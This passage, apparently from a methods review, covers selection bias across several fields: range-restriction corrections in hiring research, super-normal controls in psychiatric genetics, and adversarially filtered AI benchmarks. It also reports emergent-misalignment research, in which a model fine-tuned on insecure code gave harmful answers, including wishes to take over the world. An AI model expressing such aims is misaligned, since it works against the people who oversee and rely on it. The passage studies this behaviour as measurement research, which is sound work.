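| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

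Range restriction explains only part of the fall. The old estimate of 0.51 for cognitive tests began as an average correlation of 0.28 in US Employment Service studies of medium-complexity jobs. Correcting for noisy ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51, so removing the second correction accounts for 0.15 of the drop. The other 0.05 comes from averaging in different studies, including later American ones and European ones with their own reliability figures.

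Oh, Le and Roth (2023) raised three objections in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. They reanalysed the calculations and concluded that the basis on which employees were hired could plausibly correlate with the test as highly as 0.90. They cited studies in which hiring 30% of applicants or fewer was not unusual. They also argued that relying on Case IV had led Sackett and colleagues to underestimate the damage to validity in concurrent studies.

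Other critics have pointed out that predictive and concurrent studies tend to find similar uncorrected correlations. If restriction were much heavier in predictive studies, those studies should find lower correlations. The similarity is some evidence against Sackett and colleagues' position, though the two kinds of study can differ in other ways that might hide such a gap.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists. Their advice was about pooled studies, where the original reports often omit how the employees were hired. They regard the settings described by Oh and colleagues as real but uncommon, and accept a modest underestimate in the remaining cases.

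I think the objection about Case IV is the strongest of the three, because a small change in the spread of test scores does not guarantee a small change in the test's validity. Suppose an employer hired the top 30% of applicants by structured interview. Sackett and colleagues report a validity of 0.42 for such interviews and a correlation of 0.30 with cognitive tests. With those figures, the spread of test scores is only about 3% smaller among employees than among applicants. If the interview predicts performance only through cognitive ability, as Case IV assumes, a test validity of 0.31 among employees corresponds to 0.32 among applicants. But interviews presumably also measure other things that predict performance, and the Case III reasoning, which uses the interview's validity, gives 0.37.

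Employers rarely hire so strictly by one score, so 0.37 is an illustration, not a new estimate. It suggests that leaving out the correction can lower the estimate by more than Sackett and colleagues allow. Using Case IV, they calculate an upper figure of 0.34 for cognitive tests under indirect restriction, or 0.36 if supervisors' ratings are noisier than they assumed. Even so, none of this justifies returning to 0.51, and they were right that researchers should not apply a U from one kind of study to every other kind.

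Later evidence mostly supports smaller corrections. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) comes close to a direct check, which is usually impossible. It compared existing and applying consumers at two large financial institutions, in studies of 2,942 and 2,880 people. The applicant groups had no range restriction. Validity did not differ significantly between existing and applying consumers, and correcting the estimates for existing consumers would probably have made them too high. Because these were consumers, not job candidates, the result provides little evidence of how strongly employers select.

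In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) examined 649 validity figures for cognitive tests and found that corrections are now minimal in about three quarters of cases. They trace much of the overcorrection to researchers who took the spread of applicants' scores from national norms. Applicants for a given occupation have become more alike, which they attribute to rising education and to employers who demand degrees. Much of the screening thus happens before anyone applies. An employer choosing among today's applicants needs the correlation in that narrower pool, so a correction back to the whole working population gives the wrong correlation for that choice.

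*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) estimates the validity of cognitive tests at 0.22 in twenty-first-century data. Jobs and applicants have changed since the older studies, so the drop from 0.31 can't be attributed to better statistics alone.

### Correcting differences between groups

The same logic applies to the standardised difference, d. Bobko, Roth and Bobko (2001) treated membership of a group as a variable with two values, so that d becomes a correlation that a researcher can correct and convert back. For direct selection on the score, the steps reduce to

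d = d′ × U × √(p′q′ / pq)

Here d′ is the difference between the two groups among those who passed, divided by the pooled standard deviation within groups. The two groups' shares are p and q among all candidates, and p′ and q′ among those who passed. U compares the spread of scores among all candidates, both groups together, with the spread among those who passed.

The earlier example of two developers with a shared pass mark shows how well this works, assuming their full pools are the same size. Dividing the gap of 0.6 percentage points among passing variants by their smaller spread gives a d′ of 0.23. U is 2.07, and the stronger developer supplies 66% of the passing variants. The formula gives 0.46, slightly below the true gap of 0.50, because the chance that a variant belongs to the stronger developer does not rise in a straight line with its score.

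When people were selected on another recorded variable, the researcher converts d to a correlation in the same way but corrects it with Case III. Li (2015) worked out a version for Case IV. It requires the same assumption as Case IV about the unrecorded basis of selection.

Existing records on group differences often mix applicants with employees. Sackett and colleagues list average differences between Black and white candidates for many selection methods, and warn that some of the figures come from employees or mixed samples with no correction for range restriction. The standardized difference (d) is 0.79 for cognitive tests, 0.23 for structured interviews and 0.54 for job knowledge tests. The job knowledge figure comes from employees because no pooled analysis of applicants existed. Hiring tends to narrow such gaps, so the difference among applicants may well be larger. If so, an employer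 using these figures to compare the methods would partly be comparing applicants with employees.

### Modelling the chance of admission

Thorndike's formulas correct a correlation. Two other methods can also estimate an average, such as the average performance if every applicant had been selected. Both use each applicant's chance of being selected.

The economist James Heckman developed his selection model in the 1970s for cases in which the people making the choice knew something that the records leave out. It has one equation for admission and one for the outcome, each with an unexplained remainder. If an interviewer noticed real talent that the application form missed, the two remainders will be correlated. Assuming that both follow normal distributions, the average outcome among admitted people with given characteristics is

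predicted outcome for such applicants + k × φ(c) / p

where p is their chance of admission, φ(c) / p is the factor L from the earlier formula for a pass mark, and k measures how strongly the hidden reasons for admission are related to the outcome. The researcher first estimates p for every applicant, including those rejected, and then estimates k from the outcomes of those admitted.

Suppose a company randomly assigns similar applicants to strict interviewers, who accept 20%, or lenient ones, who accept 80%. L is 1.40 for the strict interviewers and 0.35 for the lenient ones, a difference of 1.05. If the strict interviewers' hires later perform 0.21 standard deviations better than the lenient ones', k is 0.21 / 1.05 = 0.20. Multiplying k by L then puts the strict interviewers' hires 0.28 standard deviations above the average applicant and the lenient interviewers' hires 0.07 above.

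This works because the choice of interviewer affects who gets in but does not directly affect performance. Heckman's model needs a variable like that, recorded for rejected applicants as well as accepted ones. Without it, the estimate of k depends entirely on the assumed bell curve, and small departures from that shape can change the estimate a lot. The model also fails if the variable does directly affect performance, for example because strict interviewers go on to train the people they hire.

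Weighting by the inverse probability of selection, which does not use the bell curve, counts each admitted person as one divided by the chance of admission for someone with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose 100 applicants have high grades and 100 have middling ones. A college admits 80 of the first group, of whom 60 graduate, and 20 of the second, of whom 10 graduate. The graduation rate among those admitted is 70%. With weights of 1.25 and 5, the 60 and 10 graduates count as 75 and 50, so the estimated rate for all 200 applicants is 62.5%.

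The method needs the recorded characteristics of the rejected applicants, but not their outcomes. It assumes that admission was effectively random among people with the same records. If the college chose the 20 middling applicants for their impressive interviews but didn't record how the interviews went, the other 80 would probably have done worse, making the 62.5% estimate too high. The weights can also become very large. An admitted student who had a 1% chance of admission counts as a hundred people, so the estimate may depend on that one student's outcome.

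The method cannot work with a strict cutoff. If the college admits nobody with middling grades, there are no such students to give extra weight to. Case II still produces an answer, but only by extending the straight line seen among the admitted students into a range where the college has no results.

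## Medical studies that screened only one group

Medical researchers often screen only one of the two groups they compare, whereas an employer's screen applies to everyone in the later analysis. Comparisons of safety-screened AI models with unscreened ones resemble the medical case. The medical screen is usually a diagnosis rather than a score with a pass mark, but the resulting errors are easy to calculate and can go in either direction.

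Most of the evidence comes from case-control studies, which compare people who already have a disorder (the cases) with another group (the controls) to test whether a genetic variant or earlier exposure is more common among the cases. The result is an odds ratio. If the odds of carrying a variant are 1 to 9 among cases and 1 to 18 among controls, the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no association.

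Schwartz and Susser (2010), in *Genome-Wide Association Studies*, treat the case-control design as a cheap way to sample a population that researchers could, in principle, follow in full. The right answer is therefore the odds ratio researchers would find by following everyone. To get it from a sample, they must draw the controls from the population that produced the cases and choose them independently of whether they carry the variant.

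*Assessment and ascertainment in psychiatric molecular genetics* (Cai, Verhulst and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of control. Normal controls don't have the disorder under study but otherwise resemble the cases. Unscreened controls come from the general population, so some have the disorder. Super-normal controls have neither the disorder under study nor other psychiatric disorders that the cases may have. Researchers use unscreened controls because screening is expensive. Super-normal controls cost more than normal ones and, according to Schwartz and Susser, are far more likely to cause bias than to remove it.

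### A link made by excluding unhealthy controls

Schwartz and Susser imagine a population of 200,000 people, 10% of whom carry a genetic variant. The variant doesn't change the risk of schizophrenia, which affects 1% of carriers and 1% of non-carriers. But 35% of carriers have a history of alcohol abuse or dependence, compared with 10% of non-carriers.

A researcher studies every case of schizophrenia and takes a 1% sample of the people without it as controls. The last row below shows what happens if the researcher also excludes people with alcohol problems from the controls but not from the cases.

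| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Odds ratio for schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 1,800 | |
| Normal controls | 198 | 1,782 | 1.00 |
| Super-normal controls | 129 | 1,603 | 1.38 |

The exclusion removes 35% of the potential controls who carry the variant but only 10% of the others. This makes carriers too rare among the controls, so they look too common among the cases. However common schizophrenia is, the false odds ratio is the share of non-carriers who pass the screen divided by the share of carriers who pass, or 0.90 / 0.65 = 1.38.

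In a companion example with normal controls, a variant that raises the risk of schizophrenia from 0.75% to 1% has an odds ratio of 1.34, so the false association is as strong as the real one. A larger sample would only make the false association look more certain, and other researchers who used super-normal controls would replicate it.

Most single variants have a much smaller effect than the gap between 35% and 10%, and Schwartz and Susser accept that the bias is minimal when no variant strongly affects the excluded disorders. They mention one real exception, a variant of the gene ALDH2 that is common in Japan and China and strongly associated with a lower risk of alcohol problems. The error would then be in the opposite direction, making the variant seem to protect against schizophrenia.

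### Unrelated disorders that seem to run together

Small errors in single variants matter more when researchers add up evidence across many variants, or across relatives. In *The super-normal control group in psychiatric genetics*, Kendler (1990) worked out the effect on family studies, in which researchers test whether the relatives of people with one disorder have high rates of another. The relatives of super-normal controls have less psychiatric illness than the general population, so if the cases weren't screened the same way, their relatives will seem to have an excess of other disorders.

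Suppose two disorders, A and B, are unrelated but each run in families. 20% of the population has B, rising to 40% among people whose sibling has it. The rate among people whose sibling doesn't have B must then be 15%, because 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 15% = 20%.

A researcher compares the siblings of people with A to the siblings of super-normal controls, who have neither disorder. Since A is unrelated to B, 20% of the siblings of people with A have B, compared with 15% of the controls' siblings. B therefore looks a third more common in the families of people with A, and a reader would probably conclude that the two disorders share a cause. With normal controls, who are not screened for B, the rate would be 20% in both groups of siblings.

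If only 2% of the population had B, and having a sibling with B still doubled the risk, the two rates would be 2.00% and 1.96%. Kendler's algebra likewise shows that the false link is strongest for disorders that are both common and highly familial.

Geneticists now study the same question without relatives. A genome-wide association study compares the frequencies of a very large number of genetic variants between cases and controls, and a genetic correlation measures how far the variants that raise the risk of one disorder also raise the risk of another. Kendler, Chatzinakos and Bacanu (2020) simulated studies of two disorders with different kinds of controls. Normal controls gave unbiased genetic correlations, but super-normal controls made them too high, and the bias was larger for common disorders and when the true correlation was low. Screening the controls' close relatives as well made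 the bias substantially worse.

Some algebra shows how the correlation arises. Let a be the difference in a variant's frequency between people with and without disorder A, and b the same difference for disorder B. Suppose a fraction K of the population has each disorder, and that a and b are small and unrelated across the genome. Excluding people with B from the controls lowers the variant's frequency among them by K × b. The study of A then measures a + Kb instead of a, and a parallel study of B, with its controls screened for A, measures b + Ka. Each result contains a little of the other disorder's effect. If a and b vary equally and the samples are large, the correlation between the two results is

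2K / (1 + K²)

For two disorders that each affect 10% of people, this formula gives a genetic correlation of 0.20 when the true value is zero. If each affects 1%, it gives 0.02. In real data, some patients have both disorders, which the formula doesn't account for, so it can't be used to correct a published figure. Still, a weak genetic correlation between two common disorders seems somewhat suspect if both studies used super-normal controls.

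*Multiple measures of depression to enhance validity of major depressive disorder* (2021) found something similar in real data from UK Biobank, a large collection of health records and genetic samples from volunteers. Controls who had filled in a mental health questionnaire were healthier than the other controls. They smoked less, weighed less for their height and rated their own health more highly. Comparing cases of depression with these controls gave larger effects and higher estimates of heritability, the share of the variation in risk that comes from genetic differences. The healthier volunteers had selected themselves by answering the questionnaire, although nobody had set out to recruit super-normal people.

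### Undetected cases among the controls

Unscreened controls usually cause the opposite error. If 15% of the population has depression, about 15% of unscreened controls have it too, and the controls' average lies 15% of the way towards that of the cases. The measured difference is then only 85% of the true one. More generally, if a fraction K of the population has the disorder and nobody screened a fraction u of the controls, then

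measured difference = true difference × (1 − uK)

Heritability estimates depend on squared differences between cases and controls, so they shrink by a factor of (1 − uK)², where u is the proportion of controls who were not screened and K is the disorder's prevalence. With no screening, the estimate for depression, which has a prevalence of 15%, is multiplied by 0.85² = 0.72, making it 28% too low. For schizophrenia, with a prevalence of 1%, it would be only 2% too low.

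The size of the dilution therefore depends on how common the disorder under study is, while the size of the false family link depends on how common the excluded disorder is. The last column below is based on the same assumption as before, that having a sibling with the excluded disorder doubles a person's risk of it.

| Share of population with the disorder in question | Unscreened controls: part of the true difference that remains | Super-normal controls: apparent excess of an unrelated disorder in cases' siblings |
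|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 5% | 95% | 6% |
| 15% | 85% | 21% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% |

Researchers studying a rare disorder can skip screening controls for it, but those studying a common one such as depression can't. Excluding people with other disorders only from the controls doesn't help in either case. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend screening controls for the disorder under study as far as possible, but otherwise keeping them representative.

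Unscreened controls do not shrink every statistic. In simulations by Kendler and colleagues, they made genetic correlations too high, especially when the true correlation was high. Simple dilution can't explain this, because it shrinks all the effects for one disorder by the same proportion, and that proportion cancels out of a correlation. A researcher can therefore expect unscreened controls to give a cautious estimate of a difference between groups, but not of a genetic correlation.

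### Healthy controls in a birth-defect registry

Researchers can rarely check their choice of controls against a known answer in real data. Poletta, López Camelo and colleagues (2012), in *Methodological Approaches to Evaluate Teratogenic Risk Using Birth Defect Registries*, came close by studying acetaminophen (paracetamol), which has no proven effect on birth defects. They used a Latin American registry of births from 1967 to 2008 and asked whether mothers of babies with each of 31 kinds of birth defect were more likely to have taken the drug in early pregnancy. They assumed the true odds ratio was 1 and counted any departure from it as bias.

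| Controls | Mothers counted as unexposed | Average bias | Significant associations with 31 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies without defects | Took no medicine | +293% | 29, all positive |
| Babies with other defects | Took no medicine | +2.6% | None |
| Babies with other defects whose mothers took some medicine | Took other medicines | −8.4% | 1, negative |

In the third design, the mothers of the cases had also all taken some medicine. A bias of 293% corresponds to an average odds ratio of 3.9, so a reader who saw only the first design's results would have concluded that a common painkiller nearly quadruples the odds of almost every birth defect.

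The healthy controls lacked birth defects, as controls in such a study should, but otherwise resembled the registry's births as a whole in the mother's age, number of pregnancies and birth weight, so they were not super-normal. Poletta and colleagues blame the interviews, in which doctors asked the mothers about medicines after the birth. A mother whose baby has a defect may search her memory harder or face more thorough questions. This would apply whatever the defect, so comparing mothers of babies with different defects largely cancels the error. Poletta and colleagues point out that other medicines also showed odds ratios of four to five with defects of every kind, which are hard to believe as real drug effects.

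The registry's totals make it doubtful that recall alone explains the odds ratio of 3.9. In the registry, 1,788 mothers of babies with defects and 2,730 mothers of babies without reported using acetaminophen, while 43,103 and 90,031 reported using no medicine. These counts give an odds ratio of only about 1.4, even though they come from the same interviews. Poletta and colleagues drew four controls per case from the same hospital and period, whereas the totals ignore differences in hospital and period, which might account for some of the gap. But the study doesn't explain the gap, so the 293% is poor evidence of how much faulty memory alone distorts an odds ratio.

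The small biases in the other two designs should also be interpreted with care. When babies with other defects serve as controls, the estimate is effectively the drug's odds ratio for one defect divided by its odds ratio for the rest. If acetaminophen doubled the risk of every defect, the estimate would be 1 and the drug would seem safe.

Epilepsy drugs can cause spina bifida. The odds ratio between the two was 12.3 with healthy controls but only 1.8 with affected controls, largely because the odds ratio between these drugs and other defects was 6.6. A Finnish study that followed pregnancies found a relative risk of 11.3, with a very wide margin of error from 2.3 to 108. The affected controls probably understated the danger of epilepsy drugs, even though they gave the right answer for a harmless drug.

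### Matching children on a noisy test

Researchers sometimes try to correct an unequal comparison by matching, which means keeping only members of the two groups with similar scores. In 1970 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher explained how this can go wrong, in *How Regression Artifacts in Quasi-Experimental Evaluations Can Mistakenly Make Compensatory Education Look Harmful*. They criticised an evaluation that had found little lasting benefit from Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor children.

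Suppose the children in a programme come from a population that averages 40 points on a test, while the available comparison children come from one that averages 60. The test has a reliability of 0.8 within each population. A researcher pairs children from the two groups who each scored 50 before the programme began.

The pairs look equal, but a score of 50 is high for the programme population and low for the comparison population. By regression to the mean, each child's expected score on a retest lies closer to the average of that child's own population. It is 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 48 for a programme child and 60 − 0.8 × 10 = 52 for a comparison child. If the programme has no effect, its children will finish 4 points behind their partners on average, and the programme will look harmful. A programme that added 3 points would still appear to lower scores by 1 point.

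The error equals the gap between the two populations multiplied by one minus the reliability, here 20 × 0.2. Adding more pairs won't reduce the error, but a more reliable test would. Random assignment to the programme would also reduce it, because both groups would then come from one population.

The Head Start evaluation had no test scores from before the programme and relied on matching and statistical adjustment for family background. Recorded background is an imperfect measure of the advantages that affect a child's scores, so the adjustment was probably incomplete. The evaluation therefore likely understated any benefit, though this doesn't establish that Head Start worked. A developer would make the same mistake by giving extra safety training to variants from a weak pool and comparing them with equally scoring variants from a strong one.

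### Remedies

The simplest remedy for super-normal controls is to apply the same exclusions to both groups. In the schizophrenia example, also excluding cases with alcohol problems leaves 130 carriers and 1,620 non-carriers among the cases, and the odds ratio returns to 1.00.

But the equal exclusion works only because, in that example, schizophrenia and alcohol problems are unrelated once carrier status is known. Suppose instead that schizophrenia doubles the rate of alcohol problems, to 70% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers. The equal exclusion then leaves 60 carriers and 1,440 non-carriers among the cases. The odds ratio is 0.52, so a variant with no effect on schizophrenia would seem to nearly halve the odds of it. This is Berkson's paradox again, since both the variant and the disorder affect who stays in the study. Excluding nobody for alcohol problems gives the correct odds ratio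 of 1.00 in both versions, so an equal rule is safest when it excludes people only for the disorder under study.

Excluding cases also changes which patients a study describes. Kendler, Ohlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the implications of case selection methods for psychiatric molecular genetic studies*, measured this in Swedish registers covering 5.8 million people. They estimated each person's genetic risk from the illnesses of relatives. When they removed everyone with an anxiety disorder from about 800,000 cases of depression, the remaining patients' average genetic risk for depression fell by roughly a quarter. Removing the few patients who also had schizophrenia changed little except the average genetic risk for schizophrenia. As with the false family link, the effect is largest when the excluded disorder is common.

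A second remedy is to use two kinds of control group whose likely errors differ. In the birth-defect registry, epilepsy drugs had an odds ratio above 1 for spina bifida whether the controls were healthy or affected, which makes a real effect more credible. For acetaminophen, the association vanished with affected controls, which is a reason to doubt the association but not proof that the drug is harmless. The comparison is informative only if the researcher can say which error each group is likely to have, because two groups with the same error, such as two sets of super-normal controls, would produce similar wrong results.

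Dilution by undetected cases is the easiest error to correct with arithmetic. A researcher who knows how common the disorder is can divide the measured difference by 1 − uK, or the heritability estimate by (1 − uK)². This correction is accurate only if the undetected cases resemble the diagnosed ones. Patients recruited in hospitals tend to be more severely ill than others with the same diagnosis, so the undetected cases among the controls are probably milder and dilute the difference less than the formula implies. The corrected figure is then somewhat too high.

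There is no such shortcut for super-normal controls, because correcting the false odds ratio of 1.38 requires knowing what shares of carriers and non-carriers the screen removed, and those shares differ between variants. Schwartz and Susser therefore want researchers to publish how they chose their controls and how common each disorder is among those controls. Without those data, they see simulating the bias under a range of assumptions as the only option.

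## Experiments with test prompts chosen because a model failed

Suppose a developer gives the same 10,000 prompts to an old model and a new one. Each model fails on 150 prompts, including 50 that both fail, so the two are equally safe on this test. If the developer builds a challenge set from the old model's failures, the old model fails on all 150 prompts in it and the new model on 50, or 33%. A reader who saw only the challenge set results would conclude that the new model fails a third as often as the old one.

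| Test set | Prompts | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 10,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Old model's failures | 150 | 100% | 33% |
| New model's failures | 150 | 33% | 100% |
| Failures of either model | 250 | 60% | 60% |

The old model's challenge set leaves out the 100 prompts on which only the new model fails. Because the old model fails on every prompt in such a set, the new model can't look worse, however unsafe it is. If the new model failed on 300 of the 10,000 prompts, including 100 of the old model's 150 failures, it would fail twice as often as the old model overall but on only 67% of the challenge set.

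### Chance failures and peculiar weaknesses

Part of the old model's 100% failure rate may be due to chance. Suppose it always fails on 100 of the 10,000 prompts and fails one time in ten on another 500. A single run will then produce about 150 failures, 50 of them by chance. If the developer reruns the old model on those 150 prompts, it will fail again on the 100 and on about 5 of the other 50. Its failure rate falls from 100% to about 70%, although the model hasn't changed.

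The rerun doesn't bring the old model's failure rate down to the new model's 33%. The rest of the gap comes from prompts that the old model reliably fails on and the new model handles. The new model has its own weaknesses too, but the challenge set doesn't contain the prompts that would expose them. Only a fresh random sample of prompts would show both models failing at the same rate of 1.5%.

The share of failures in a safety challenge set that are due to chance depends on how the developer ran the old model. In Larsen's study, verdicts often changed between tries, so a set built from single tries probably contains many chance failures. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives the same answer, so rerunning it would show hardly any bias, even if the set consisted entirely of weaknesses specific to that model.

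### Filtering one test with eighteen models

Adversarial filtering is the use of a model to remove easy items from a test. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports an early controlled experiment on it with 18 language models and four English tasks. In two of the tasks, MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and Social IQa, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Each model served in turn as the filter, and all 18 then took each filtered test.

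Phang and colleagues first briefly trained the filter model on the task and recorded the list of numbers it used internally to represent each item. They then trained many simple classifiers on these numbers, each using a random part of the training data. The researchers removed any test item that enough classifiers got right, and repeated the process until each round removed few items. The models that later took the test were trained separately from the filters, even when both started from the same base model. So if models that shared a base model with the filter did worse, chance in one model's answers is unlikely to be the reason.

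On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. On the version filtered with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Stronger filters also lowered scores on the other three tasks, though less on the two common-sense tests.

The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters narrowed the scores to roughly 35% to 45%, so a few items could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues accept that this alone would make rankings unstable. But it doesn't explain why nearly all the models that shared a base model with the filter fell, mostly by several places, and none rose. Random reshuffling would have moved some of the lower-ranked ones up.

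Stronger filtering also left items on which people agreed less. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and at least three had to agree on the label. Some of the low-agreement items may be hard, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. Filtering a safety test for failures would probably select similar prompts, including some where the grader was wrong or where people disagree about whether the model should refuse. A model that gives a defensible answer to such a prompt would still count as unsafe.

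Writing items to fool a particular model seems to have a similar effect. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, a sentence-pair test, the writers tried to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. Phang and colleagues found that most models they tested on those rounds scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. They could examine only two targeted models and drew no firm conclusion.

### Grammar questions that fooled a panel

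The models in that experiment had at most 1.5 billion parameters. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) looked for the same bias in much newer models. Its benchmark tests whether models can tell if a sentence contains a grammatical error, in 30 languages. Professional linguists wrote the sentences, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of the five models on a panel misjudged it. Burkert and colleagues then kept the hardest 50 sentences with an error and the hardest 50 without one in each language. They ran the panel at temperature 0, so few of its failures were due to chance.

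The models' scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect answers, 0 for guessing and negative for a model that is wrong more often than right. The best models reach only 0.36. Three panel models score below 0: DeepSeek V3.1 (−0.19), GPT-4o (−0.24) and Llama 4 Maverick (−0.31). But the lowest score, −0.34, is Qwen3 235B's, and that model was not on the panel, so models from different developers share some of the weaknesses that the selected sentences expose.

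To measure the bias, Burkert and colleagues took one developer's family of models at a time and kept only the sentences that had fooled at least two of the four panel models outside that family. Scores tend to rise on these subsets because they are easier, so the researchers subtracted the average change among all other models from the family's own change. A positive result means that having a member on the panel had lowered the family's scores relative to other models.

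| Family | Panel member | Extra change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | +0.113 | +0.094 to +0.133 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.069 | +0.058 to +0.079 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.068 | +0.060 to +0.077 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.022 | +0.013 to +0.032 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | −0.014 | −0.021 to −0.006 |

Sampling noise in a single model's score is about 0.03 to 0.04. The bias is clearly larger than this noise for Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, so the benchmark makes their models look worse than they should compared with other developers' models. For Google and OpenAI, the bias is smaller than the noise and would matter only in a near tie.

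The disadvantage also reached models that were never on the panel. Grok 4.1 Fast isn't on the leaderboard, so xAI's +0.068 comes entirely from Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. Excluding the panel members, Meta's figure is +0.116 and DeepSeek's is +0.058. A developer that builds safety challenge sets from its own earlier models, as OpenAI does, could therefore overstate how much its new models improve on their predecessors, while making them look worse than they are against a competitor's models. This won't always happen, since having GPT-4o on the panel did not disadvantage OpenAI's other models.

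The check probably understates the bias. Burkert and colleagues ranked qualifying sentences by how many of the five panel models they fooled. Of the sentences that fooled two panel models, 62% ended up in the benchmark, compared with 81% of those that fooled three. A sentence that had fooled two other models was therefore more likely to get in if it also fooled Llama 4 Maverick, so the subset chosen without Llama 4 Maverick still depends on it. Repeating the whole selection without that model would avoid this, but Burkert and colleagues only narrowed down the sentences already in the benchmark.

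Burkert and colleagues also ran five models on 541 sentences that at most one panel model had got wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 on these, compared with 0.36 on the benchmark, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.68, compared with −0.16. They chose these sentences partly because most of the panel got them right, which is selection in the opposite direction from the benchmark's, though they describe the set as free of adversarial selection. Scores on a random sample of the linguists' sentences would probably fall between those on the two sets.

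### Keeping every question that any model failed

For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, a test about everyday life in Taiwan, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check for bias, they chose questions using six of the models and tested the seventh. When the seventh was a middling model, it scored within about 3 percentage points of the average of the six, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the selection had almost no bias.

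Their figures also allow a more direct comparison between a model's score on questions chosen without it and its score on the published set. Llama-3.3-70B got 52.9% on the 1,505 questions chosen using the other six models. The published set adds the 191 questions that only this model failed, which lowers its score to 46.9%. Taking part in the selection therefore lowered its score by 6 points. Mistral-Large, the strongest of the seven, lost less than 1 point because there were only 17 questions that it alone failed.

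The published set is still fair among the seven models. All seven had answered the 969 removed questions correctly, so each lost 969 correct answers and kept all of its failures. The set combining both models' failures in the opening example gives them equal scores for the same reason.

Models outside the group of seven used for selection have an advantage on the published set. Qwen3.8-27B, which took no part in the selection, scored 72.0% on all 2,665 questions and 59.0% on the published set. These percentages imply that the filter removed about 51 questions it had failed. One of the seven with the same 72.0% would have scored 56.0% on the published set. On the full set, gemma-4-31B, one of the seven, was 1.9 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B, but the two tied at 59.0% on the published set. Huang and colleagues cite this tie as a sign that the ranking survived.

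The public leaderboard now lists 108 models, so nearly all of them are outsiders. The advantage is probably small for the strongest models, which would have answered almost all of the removed questions correctly anyway.

Filtering questions against one model can also leave in clues that a stronger model can use to guess the answers. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal multiple-choice questions filtered until Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% when given the answer options without the question. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions under the same conditions.

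### Questions picked for showing misalignment

The three main experiments above tested language and general knowledge, but there is also a well-known case from safety research. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example by expressing a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

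Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing the answers, because the answers showed interesting behaviour. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had pre-registered. The 20% rate supports the claim that the behaviour exists, but it is a poor estimate of how often such a model misbehaves. Some of the difference between the two rates may also come from the questions' subject matter.

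Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment and compared the insecure-code model with a control model trained on secure code. On a scale where higher scores mean better-aligned answers, the insecure-code model scored 11.7 points lower than the control on the eight selected questions and 6.5 points lower on the 48.

| Questions | Insecure-code model | Control model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 selected | 84.1% | 95.7% | 11.7 points |
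| 48 pre-registered | 83.4% | 89.9% | 6.5 points |

The insecure-code model did about equally well on both lists. The gap was wider on the selected questions because the control model did better on them. Questions that draw bad answers from both models don't show the effect of insecure code clearly, so researchers looking for striking examples may have passed over them. The selection could therefore have raised the control model's score more than it lowered the insecure-code model's. Most of the gap came from two of the eight questions, which asked the model what it would wish for and what it would do as ruler of the world.

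In the repeated experiment, 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers to the eight questions counted as misaligned, compared with 20% in the original. Regression to the mean predicts a fall when questions are chosen based on one set of results, but differences in training, grading or the treatment of incoherent answers could also have caused it.

Schreiber and Goldstein also wrote 240 new prompts and found a standardised difference (d) between the two models of 0.60 on these and 0.78 on the eight selected questions. They think d is probably smaller on the new prompts because nobody picked them for their results. But the gap in percentage points is larger on the new prompts, 13.4 against 11.7. Their d is smaller only because the scores are more spread out, so the lower d is weak evidence about selection.

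Other researchers have reused questions from the original study. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) combines them with a second list, for a total of 44, and finds that models are more likely to give misaligned answers to the questions about safety and harm. The overall rate of misaligned answers therefore depends on the mix of questions. Using such a list to compare new models with each other is less of a problem than using it to compare them with the model whose answers guided the choice of questions.

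### Ways to choose and weight prompts

The simplest fix is to select prompts with a model that is not in the comparison. If a third model has 150 failures and shares 50 of them with the old model and 50 with the new one, both fail on 33% of its challenge set. But if the third model comes from the old model's developer and shares 90 failures with the old model and still 50 with the new one, the rates become 60% and 33%. The M-GATE results suggest this is a realistic worry. A set chosen with an outside model also misses weaknesses which that model lacks, such as a jailbreak that works only on the new model.

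Leaving out one model family at a time is useful when the selection used models from many developers. It requires a record of which models failed on which prompts. It can show which families the selection put at a disadvantage, but it doesn't produce a single fair ranking, because each family is tested on a different subset of prompts.

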